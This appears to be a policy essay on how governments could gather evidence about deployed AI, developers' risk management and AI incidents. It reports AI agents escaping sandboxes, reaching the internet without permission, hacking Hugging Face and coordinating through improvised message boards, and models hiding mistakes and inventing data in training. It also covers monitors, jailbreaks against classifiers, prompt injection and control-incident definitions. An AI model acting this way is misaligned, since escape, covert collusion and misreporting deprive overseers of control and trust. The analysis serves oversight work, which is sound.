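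Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which became law in July, postponed both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements such a system must meet. Until these rules and requirements apply, a provider has nothing to check its data against. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, which include employment according to National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

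The regulation also limits what a government could learn by exempting high-risk systems already on the market before the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an unchanged CV-screening tool from 2026 without its provider ever having to produce a monitoring plan. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

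The regulation also removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Union said the change would let providers fit the monitoring to their own organizations. But if each provider designs its own format, the results may be impossible to combine.

### What practitioners told NIST

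The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, studied why monitoring AI in use is hard by holding three workshops in April and May 2025 with federal agencies, companies and academics, and by reviewing 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) divides monitoring into six categories and lists the problems in each.

| Category | Question | Problems found |
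|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Too few reliable sets of correct answers to compare with; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little knowledge of who the users are, what they intend and how the system changes their behaviour |
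| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Some systems may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | The rules are complex and changing; few organizations track breaches of their terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; incident records can miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

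Several problems are common to all six. Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring, and arrangements for sharing information along the supply chain are immature. Monitoring is expensive, qualified staff are scarce, and companies have little incentive to disclose information that could hurt them. The participants had not settled who should do the monitoring or how often. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

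These findings support the claim that information stays within separate companies. Rao and colleagues cite research that found a developer does not know how people use its model unless the companies deploying it collect that information and pass it on. Workshop participants added that employees use AI at work through personal accounts, which means a survey of employers would miss some use that a host could count.

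The findings also give a government reason to be modest about what it asks for. Participants mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get. A statistics office could make this mistake by counting requests, which hosts can supply immediately, and neglecting harm to applicants, which takes years of work to measure. Participants also raised Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. The figures on closed accounts look especially vulnerable to this.

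Rao and colleagues report broad agreement that somebody should monitor AI systems after release, but this supports Stein's proposal less strongly than it might seem. People who attend a workshop on monitoring probably already think it worthwhile. The literature search started from five works, including both of Stein's from 2024 and Whittlestone and Clark's from 2021, and Stein reviewed a draft. The NIST study also covers only AI systems and the components they interact with directly, so it leaves out adoption, social indicators and economic trends, which make up much of what Stein and colleagues want governments to track.

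### Privacy

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a government. Stein and colleagues regard chat logs as the most sensitive item on their list. There are three main ways to learn from usage without exposing users, and each has a drawback.

Aggregation means that companies hand over totals and keep the text. Most of the nine data points are totals, as are the only figures the CV example needs (a volume, a share and a gap). More detailed totals are more useful but also more revealing. A national count of therapy chats identifies nobody, but a count for one village on one evening might identify someone. Rao and colleagues cite a source that describes this as a trade-off between privacy and granularity. They also cite a warning that records of an AI agent's activity can identify its user through times and details, even when the agent's identifier reveals nothing.

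Researchers can study the conversations themselves if users consent. WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, came from users who agreed to share them. But people who know that others will read their chats may write differently, and those with the most to hide will probably not take part. Such a collection could therefore be bad for estimating how many people misuse a chatbot, even if it is good for studying how the chatbot flatters its users.

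Privacy-preserving analysis leaves the records where they are stored. Stein and Dunlop describe software that lets researchers analyse data on a server without seeing it. Anthropic's Clio tool produces aggregated findings from users' conversations. Rao and colleagues note that Clio cannot establish for certain what a user intended, that its findings may not hold for other companies' systems, and that chat data does not directly show AI's full effects on society.

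Audits for bias may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin or health. The EU's July regulation permits providers and deployers to process such data for this purpose in exceptional cases, provided they have no other effective way to check for bias, delete the data afterwards and give no other party access to it. A government could therefore learn how differently a tool treats different groups without receiving applicants' records.

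None of this removes the political danger. Stein and Dunlop write that government scanning of chats would limit political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. Companies already scan chats to find and close the accounts of state-backed hackers, and Stein and colleagues point out that this is mostly automatic and that few people read the chats. But users can leave a company whose practices they dislike more easily than they can leave a state.

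There are arguments for restricting usage monitoring to businesses that run autonomous AI agents or work in high-risk industries. This looks like a reasonable place to start, since it would probably cover CV screening and critical infrastructure and exclude private conversations. But the government would learn little about people who confide in a chatbot every night, and would have to study them through surveys and volunteers.

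### Models without a central host

A rule requiring hosts to report usage would not cover models that people run on their own computers. One participant in the NIST workshops said, "Open-weight models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract." Rao and colleagues list the downstream effects of such models as a barrier to measuring large-scale impacts.

Cloud companies could fill part of the gap in data on open-weight models, since some of these models run on rented servers. They could at least report how much computing power goes to running models. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that cloud companies request documentation from customers who train models, and a government could extend this to customers who run them on a large scale.

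A government can also collect data without going through the host. A business can answer the Census Bureau's survey whichever model it uses and wherever that model runs. Employers' records of who got an interview would show a gap between groups even if the screening model ran on an office computer, though they would not show that the model caused it. Invisible watermarks in AI output could in principle reveal use that no host reports, but Rao and colleagues cite research finding that people can easily remove them from text.

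The AI use that hosts can't see is unlikely to be a random sample. A large employer has little reason to move its CV screening to its own machines just to stay out of a monthly total, but a fraudster has a strong reason to avoid being counted, and compulsory reporting by hosts might encourage such a move. Figures on misuse would then fall while misuse continued. A government could detect some of the unseen use by comparing hosts' totals with business surveys, though this would miss fraudsters, who don't answer surveys. If businesses report using more AI while hosts' totals stay flat, use outside the hosts' view is probably growing.

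## The case for reporting on how developers manage risk

Usage and impact data come from products that people already use. Some researchers think a government needs to find out earlier whether developers of the most capable models can control what they are building. These researchers want developers to report on their tests, their safeguards and the people in charge of them, including for unreleased models.

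In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments measure AI with no more access than a customer has. Both have since called for governments to have more access. In 2023, Whittlestone co-wrote a proposal for the British government to receive reports on models still in training. Clark co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which urges governments to consider requiring developers to report how much of their research AI does.

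An incident in July 2026 shows what usage data would miss. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to work separately on a cybersecurity test. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. No customer was using these agents, so a monthly count of customers' requests would not have included their activity.

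A developer's capacity to mitigate risk can be divided into four layers: its written policy, its resources, the tested performance of its safeguards, and its demonstrated response when something goes wrong. Each layer needs its own indicators, because a developer can have an excellent policy but no staff available to respond to an incident at night.

### Written policy

Safety frameworks are the easiest evidence to collect because many developers publish them. A government can check which elements each framework contains. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous skill at which a company must add safeguards. Eleven policies cover the security of model weights, which are a model's trained parameters.

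A government could also grade the content of developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs this process. Such a grade is more informative than a count of a framework's elements, but it still measures only what a company has promised to do.

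Frameworks also show who has authority. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The framework does not show how often the leadership has rejected the group's advice. That number would be a better indicator than the text, although zero rejections could mean either that the leaders always follow the advice or that the group has stopped recommending things they would refuse.

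A company can also have more than one policy. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. OpenAI acknowledges in the new document that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently and that only the new one depends on legal thresholds for computing power. An official who collected only the document written for the law could therefore miss part of how OpenAI manages risk.

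### Resources

Possible indicators of resources include the number of people who work on safeguards and the money and computing power available to them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, for example, describes a system that monitors OpenAI's models during research. The system reads the step-by-step reasoning a model produces before it acts and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator. OpenAI put the computing power this requires at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use when they run.

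OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing power goes to the work it monitors, so the 20% figure does not show how much monitoring adds overall. Monitoring would add 10% to the total if the monitored work were half of everything its models do, and 2% if it were a tenth. The figure also measures how much computing power monitoring uses, so a developer that made its monitoring twice as efficient would report 10% instead of 20% and be no less safe. Knowing which work is monitored is more useful, and OpenAI was more specific about this. It monitors all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, and all use of its Astra model.

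Staff numbers are becoming harder to interpret because AI does more of the work. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that its AI systems completed 1% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. A safety team that stayed the same size over those five months would have had far more AI-generated work to check. A government could ask developers what share of changes to the training pipeline an expert reviews and how long a review takes on average.

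Outsiders also cannot tell from a single figure whether a developer keeps its promises about resources. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources towards safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for training or testing. Without figures from before and after the move, outsiders cannot judge how large it was or whether it lasted.

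### Tested performance

A filter may fail even if a developer has described it and paid for it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced "Safeguards Reports", which are meant to set out how the company designs safeguards and verifies that they work. They accompany reports on whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews both. Reports like these could give a government indicators such as the share of planted attacks that a monitor caught, or the hours an expert needed to get past a filter.

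There is good evidence that outsiders find weaknesses developers have missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring and securing its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden requests or answers. The testers found ways past them, including requests written in cipher and "universal jailbreaks", which defeat the safeguards for many different requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

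A count of vulnerabilities rises with the effort put into finding them. A developer that lets an expert attack its systems for three weeks therefore looks worse on that measure than one that allows no such testing.

Catch rates also don't measure how many real attacks get through. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of planted attacks and does as well on real ones. If a developer's agents make 20 attempts a month to break their limits, the monitor will miss about one, but if they make 2,000, it will miss about 100. Real attempts may be harder to spot than planted ones, especially if the model has learned how the monitor works. So a catch rate means little unless the developer also reports who designed the attacks, how long they had, what they knew about the monitor and how many agents it covers.

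### Demonstrated response

In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system that tracks and can stop the jobs in which its researchers run models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how Control Room stops a job. When monitoring finds a job that should stop, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job asks the model for output, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds because servers temporarily store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all such requests until it works again.

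Few indicators of capacity are as precise, and a government could ask every frontier developer for the same figure. But the 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order to stop. Two months earlier, an OpenAI agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox and run for two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). If most of that time passed before anyone noticed the agent or decided to act, a 35-second halt would have saved very little time. A government would therefore also need to know how long the developer took to detect the problem and to give the order.

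The figure also has a limited scope. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and is being extended to other research, while the public services have separate emergency procedures. Stopping a model also does not bring back a file it has already uploaded.

How quickly a developer tells others about an incident is also part of its response. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents, the earliest from October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, models hid mistakes and invented missing historical data during training. OpenAI now aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases will take longer. Because OpenAI chooses the track for each case, a perfect record on the six-day target could mean that it put difficult cases on a slower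 track. The date when staff first noticed the problem would be harder to manipulate.

A developer's willingness to stop its own work is also evidence of how well it manages risk. Heath reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026, which suggests that somebody there had the authority to put safety ahead of speed. But a developer that has never paused is hard to judge, since it may be better at containment, worse at detecting problems or less willing to stop.

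### Reports before a model is finished

In 2023, three leading developers promised the British government early access to their models. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that access alone would give officials enough warning and proposed a voluntary pilot to supplement it. Developers would send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a government policy unit. They would file the first version before training, ideally at least a month ahead, and fuller versions during training and before and after release.

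A developer would report every test for harmful tendencies or dangerous skills, with the results, the people involved and the safeguards in place during testing. It would also report the computing power used for training, including the number of operations, the training time, and which chips it used, where they were and who provided them. Developers already have the computing figures because they must budget for a training run, and officials could use them to forecast what later models might do. Mulani and Whittlestone argue that direct access to a model can't replace the reports, because the reports would include tests that officials lacked the skill to run and would arrive before the model was finished.

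The pilot would have needed only a policy manager and two experts, and it would have covered only the most general or computing-intensive new models. Officials would have learned more about what a model could do than about whether its developer could manage the risks. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a broader briefing paper that both researchers co-wrote that August, recommended more model reporting to regulators, alongside monitoring after release and measures of job displacement. It treated developers' risk management and AI's impacts as parts of one monitoring effort.

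### Who receives what

Developers have good reasons not to tell everybody everything. To address this, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers send different information to different recipients.

| Information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data and methods, computing power, current and planned uses | Government |
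| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, incidents, near misses, signs of dangerous skills | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, screening of staff and customers, occasions when procedures failed | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

If a developer found that its model could discover unknown flaws in software, for example, other developers would learn about this ability, the tests that revealed it and the safeguards against it, but not about the model's design or training data. Only developers that contribute information would receive any, which gives each developer a reason to join and prevents free-riding.

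Kolt and colleagues also propose protections for companies that report. Other developers and outside experts would receive reports without the company's name, although the government would normally know it. If reporting were compulsory, a safe harbour would protect companies from liability arising from taking part, and companies that misreported negligently or deliberately would face penalties. If it were voluntary, developers could pay a bond in advance and get it back in instalments for as long as they took part in good faith.

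The protections have limits. There are few frontier developers, and Kolt and colleagues concede that readers might recognize a company from the tests it ran. Companies may keep quiet about their worst failures if the safe harbour is narrow, but a broad one may let them escape responsibility for a failure by reporting it.

Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors were based. The proposal therefore reflects some knowledge of why developers hesitate, and perhaps some sympathy with their reasons.

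### Models that work inside the company

Charnock and colleagues apply the idea to internal deployment and list questions in four categories. They weigh the risks of disclosure in each category and suggest ways to reduce them.

| Category | Sample question | Risks of disclosing | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What share of internal computing power goes to internally deployed models? | Reveals research strategy and may make competitors speed up | Publish summary or indexed figures, and give details only to regulators or under confidentiality agreements |
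| Usage | Do the models work without human steering for seconds, hours or days? | Reveals trade secrets and may attract scrutiny | Publish a general description, and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | How has the developer stress-tested its safeguards? | Shows attackers or a misaligned model what to avoid | Redact the public version, and send the rest through secure channels |
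| Governance | Who may use the models, and which uses are forbidden? | Exposes weak processes and lets competitors excuse their own | Publish a summary, and keep outside reviews confidential |

Confidential reporting protects a developer's trade secrets better than it protects the developer from embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues accept that a regulator may still find the developer's practices inadequate, but reporting is largely meant to reveal such problems. They think finding a weakness early is in the developer's interest anyway. This is probably true if the weakness is cheap to fix, but less obviously true if fixing it would delay the developer's next model.

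One proposal is for developers to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of their models changes significantly. It would be more convenient to instead add a section on internal use to the document they publish with each new model. But a model used for a year to run evaluations or do research, without contributing to a particular release, might then never appear in a report.

For developers that find the full list too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues choose four priorities:

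- the worrying behaviours the developer monitors and its planned responses
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones
- the safety mitigations in place
- the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and the methods of review

### When AI does the research

Developers now use AI for much of the work of building better AI. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI systems were writing over 80% of its approved code, up from low single digits in January 2025. Chan and colleagues worry about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less.

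Whether this can happen depends partly on the returns to research effort, or *r*, which measures whether research labour grows fast enough to overcome diminishing returns once AI does all the research. Better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, but each further advance is harder to find.

- If *r* < 1, the growing difficulty wins and progress fades.
- If *r* = 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at the same rate.
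- If *r* > 1, the growing workforce wins and progress accelerates.

Estimates of *r* from three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that this is uncertain, because the data are limited and a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow progress.

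Better estimates need data that only developers have, such as how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider requiring standardized reports, to themselves and to independent auditors, on three subjects:

- **How likely an explosion is**, including how far computing power, data and slow processes such as training runs limit progress.
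- **Whether one has begun**, for instance the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient.
- **Whether people remain in control**, including who decides to use a research system more widely inside the company, how staff oversee it and what incidents it has caused.

The indicators of speed also matter for judging how well developers can mitigate risk. A review team that needs a month to check a month's changes will fall behind if the same number arrives in three days, even if its policy, staff and methods are as good as before. A government that tracked only safeguards would not see that the team was falling behind.

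Existing figures are hard to combine. Anthropic measures AI's share of code and of research work, while in the passages that Chan and colleagues quote, OpenAI and Google say only that AI assists with nearly all such work, which could mean anything from suggesting a line of code to running an experiment overnight.

Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz are among the paper's co-authors. Some senior people at the companies that would have to report evidently think governments should consider making that reporting mandatory.

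### What the law asks for

Three sets of rules from 2025 already require some reporting of this kind. California's SB 53 became law in September and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the website TensorFeed. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers" with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025 and gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

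Charnock and colleagues set out what the three contain on risk management and internal use.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Large frontier developers publish a framework on how they apply mitigations and check that these are adequate before release or extensive internal use | Frameworks, with similar wording on internal use | Commitments on internal governance |
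| Internal use | Framework covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get round oversight | Framework covers the same risk | Model reports describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to build or evaluate other models |
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk assessments | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk | Part of the model report |

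SB 53 and the EU Code also require reports of serious incidents within set deadlines.

The laws go further than the 2023 pilot in one respect, since SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on internal use. But they require less detail than Charnock and colleagues or Chan and colleagues want, because neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal deployment a developer should disclose. Chan and colleagues add that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't name the indicators to report.

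The duties in the table fit written policy better than they fit the other three layers. A quarterly summary could include a monitor's catch rate or the time it took to stop an agent, but a developer could probably also comply with a few paragraphs of prose. Without a common format, an official might be unable to compare two developers' summaries, or even one developer's summaries from quarter to quarter.

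### What a government can do with the reports

A government can use developers' findings to make its own decisions. Mulani and Whittlestone expected experts to turn training run reports into advice for regulators, standards bodies and security planners. Officials might use a rise in computing power, for example, to judge how soon they needed a policy ready. This approach costs the government little and spares it from repeating tests that the developer has already run, but its decisions can be only as good as the reports.

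A government can also test the findings, as the British and American testers did when they attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. METR has since assessed risks from internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues call this the first such assessment across companies. Testing requires skilled people and the developer's cooperation, or legal powers if the developer refuses.

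Finally, a government can give developers pooled information that no single developer has. In one of the six incidents that Fried and Sabin describe, models in separate training samples used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange requests and answers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also improvised a message board. A developer that sees this once may dismiss it as an oddity. A public body that received reports from every frontier developer could find out whether it was happening elsewhere and tell all of them what to look for.

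Of these uses, only pooling information gives developers something they cannot get on their own. It could directly improve their ability to manage risk, as well as measure that ability. But a warning about a weakness also helps anyone who wants to exploit it, so a leak could do serious damage.

### Paperwork and safety

One objection to reporting is that it rewards developers for good documents, which are easier to produce than safe systems. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives this objection some support. The framework it published in May covered cyberattacks, loss of control, security and incident response. Less than two months later, its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later told Fried and Sabin that its incidents happened partly because it had lacked sufficient security controls, and many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented a good number of them. This shows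 that a developer can publish a framework while lacking sufficient controls, though it doesn't show that writing the framework took effort away from security.

Reporting could make developers less safe. Mulani and Whittlestone warn that a developer may avoid a test if it would have to disclose a bad result, as do Kolt and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues add that pressure to publish may discourage a company from examining its own governance too closely, and that developers might treat a list of required disclosures as all they need to do.

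In reply, Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Charnock and colleagues also expect most of the cost to come at the start, because later reports can reuse evaluations and other documents that developers already produce. The research on audits is only indirect evidence about AI developers, and the paper does not estimate the costs. The stronger reply is that outside testers have repeatedly found weaknesses when developers gave them access, and the companies have then fixed at least some of them.

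The objection's force depends on what a government asks for. It is strongest against written policies, but it also applies to the four priorities that Charnock and colleagues recommend. A developer could answer the first three with a description, and only the fourth, the share of changes that experts review, clearly calls for a number. The four do not include the question about stress-testing safeguards, which is much harder to answer with good writing. Charnock and colleagues chose the priorities partly because they would burden companies little, and the least burdensome disclosures tend to be closest to paperwork.

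A government could require every frontier developer to run the same set of tests and report the results, so that none could protect itself by avoiding them. The safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues propose would help reduce the incentive to avoid voluntary tests.

Documents also matter more when a decision depends on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. Its aspirational standard is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Under such a rule, poor evidence would delay a developer, provided that someone other than the team eager to continue training judged whether the evidence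 was good enough.

An unannounced drill would be even harder to pass with paperwork alone. A regulator could have a harmless test agent leave its sandbox at a time unknown to the staff on duty, then ask the developer to report when its systems detected the escape, when someone gave the order to stop the agent, and when it stopped.

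## The case for starting with incident reports

Supporters of incident reporting would start with records of cases in which an AI system failed. There are fewer of these to read than usage figures and risk summaries, which a government receives whether or not anything has gone wrong and needs staff to review. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that a reporting system doesn't necessarily require a new agency or massive spending, because a government can start small and expand it.

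Incidents also provide evidence that tests before release cannot, since released models continue to surprise their developers. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) add in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that a company has less discretion over incident reports than over periodic assessments of its own risks, because an event triggers each report. But the company still decides whether an event was serious enough to count as an incident.

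The proposal predates the incidents of 2026. Dixon and Frase complained in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that the United States had no concerted policy for documenting AI incidents and learning from them. Shaffer Shane made the case for Britain in *AI incident reporting*, noting that news outlets had recorded over 10,000 safety incidents since 2014. Industry accepts part of the argument too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that it wants actionable information to reach the right people in time. Most of the disagreement is about which events a company must report, to whom and how soon.

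### Two designs for a reporting system

Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford describe adverse event reporting as passive monitoring, in which a public agency waits for others to send it specified information about specified events. This is cheap because the agency's staff don't have to look for failures, but they learn only of failures somebody else has noticed.

The Stanford group reviewed 21 studies of existing reporting systems and compared the designs of 11 systems, from drug safety to data breaches. Only one of the 11, the AI Incident Database, covers AI in general, and no government runs it. The group recommends making a narrow core of reporting compulsory and leaving the rest voluntary.

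- **Who reports.** The main AI developers must report, because they know most about how their systems fail. Companies that build on a model, and the people who use it, may report if they wish.
- **What they report.** The compulsory part begins with severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour that emerges in a model, and security breaches. Less severe harms go into the voluntary part.
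- **When.** The precedents they cite are short. Developers of automated driving systems have one day to submit accident data, and a US law of 2022 gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours after they become aware of a cyber incident.
- **What follows.** Reports go to the agency that already deals with the product, so a failure in an AI medical device would go to the Food and Drug Administration. The agency can warn other companies, use powers it already has, such as recalls, or show Congress that it lacks a power it needs.

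They keep the core narrow because agencies that receive too many trivial reports can miss the serious ones, and because companies comply only superficially with vague duties. They also want the list of reportable events reviewed regularly, since any list drawn up now will go out of date. California, for example, has amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers.

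The claim that all this is cheap needs qualifying. Gailmard and colleagues cite the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as one success. In 2022 it started a pilot scheme that warned more than 7,600 organizations about weaknesses in their systems and led to over 3 million fixes. They call CISA's budget of just under $3 billion relatively modest, but the US AI Safety Institute had $10 million in 2024, roughly a three-hundredth as much. CISA does far more than handle reports, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but receiving reports is clearly much cheaper than acting on them.

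Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, for a single national database with a similar division between compulsory and voluntary reports. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could choose to report near misses and operational failures. The government would get warning of emerging threats, and companies that saw several similar incidents could look for a common cause.

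A central database makes it easier to connect failures caused by the same general-purpose model. Without one, if a single flaw causes failures in a hospital, a bank and a car, three agencies may each record an isolated incident. Gailmard and colleagues would address this by adding cross-references between existing systems, which spares companies a new reporting channel but works only if officials recognize that a case is relevant to another agency.

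Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden companies and might produce little useful information. He would accept a narrower focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, which is fairly close to the compulsory core of either design. He also worries that reports will invite lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmaire's organization argues that a company that took part in safety monitoring and fixed what it found can show a court that it acted reasonably. That seems right, but a company that reported a weakness and didn't fix it would have created evidence against itself.

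### When the AI system is the source

The scope of any reporting duty depends on what counts as an incident. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that harmed, or could have harmed, individuals, property or the environment. This includes near misses, which most of the laws leave out.

US officials changed their definitions during 2026. In May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of AI incident in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data. The second covers harm caused by the use or malfunction of an AI system, as when a criminal uses a model to help create a bioweapon or a chatbot encourages a user's delusions.

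Five months later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It introduces the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. The definition doesn't require harm, or even an effect on anybody outside the company.

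The agencies contrast this with a cybersecurity incident. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or the information on it is the target. In a control incident, an AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without instruction. Either can also happen alone:

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a developer's model weights | No | Yes |
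| An agent breaks into another company's server uninstructed | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a significant payment that nobody authorized | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them | Not primarily, because the attacker instructed it | Yes, if it endangers a system or its data |

The distinction matters because a reporting channel for cyberattacks would miss an agent that sends an unauthorized payment or moves a machine it should have left alone. A control incident also needs a different remedy, since the developer has to find out why its own system ignored a limit rather than keep an outside attacker out. But establishing whether an agent acted under someone's instructions can take weeks, so a first report should probably not wait for the classification.

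The agencies define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It would be a near miss, for example, if an agent found a working password for an outside system and staff ended the test before the agent logged in.

The weak point in these definitions is the word "significant". Bloomberg Government mentions an agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices. Nobody authorized the purchase, but few people would want a federal report about it. The agencies leave common severity scores to future work and advise each organization to set its own criteria in the meantime. Until the agencies agree on a scale, two developers may report very different numbers of incidents for the same set of events.

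### Five sets of rules

Existing laws that require incident reports have much narrower triggers. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the deadlines and triggers in these state laws with those in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

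| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | Mostly not covered | Only if the event meets the trigger |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities | Mostly not covered | Only if the event meets the trigger |
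| SB 315 (Illinois) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities | Mostly not covered | Only if the event meets the trigger |
| Article 55 (EU) | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | Not covered | Unclear |
| Federal practices (US) | Control incident | None that binds a company | NIST, NSA and CISA | Covered | Covered, including training and tests |

SB 53, as enacted in 2025, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from a breach involving a model's weights and the other from loss of control over a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside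 a test designed to provoke it. This kind requires no injury, so it comes closest to covering a near miss.

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said in guidance that serious cybersecurity breaches also count, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance isn't binding.

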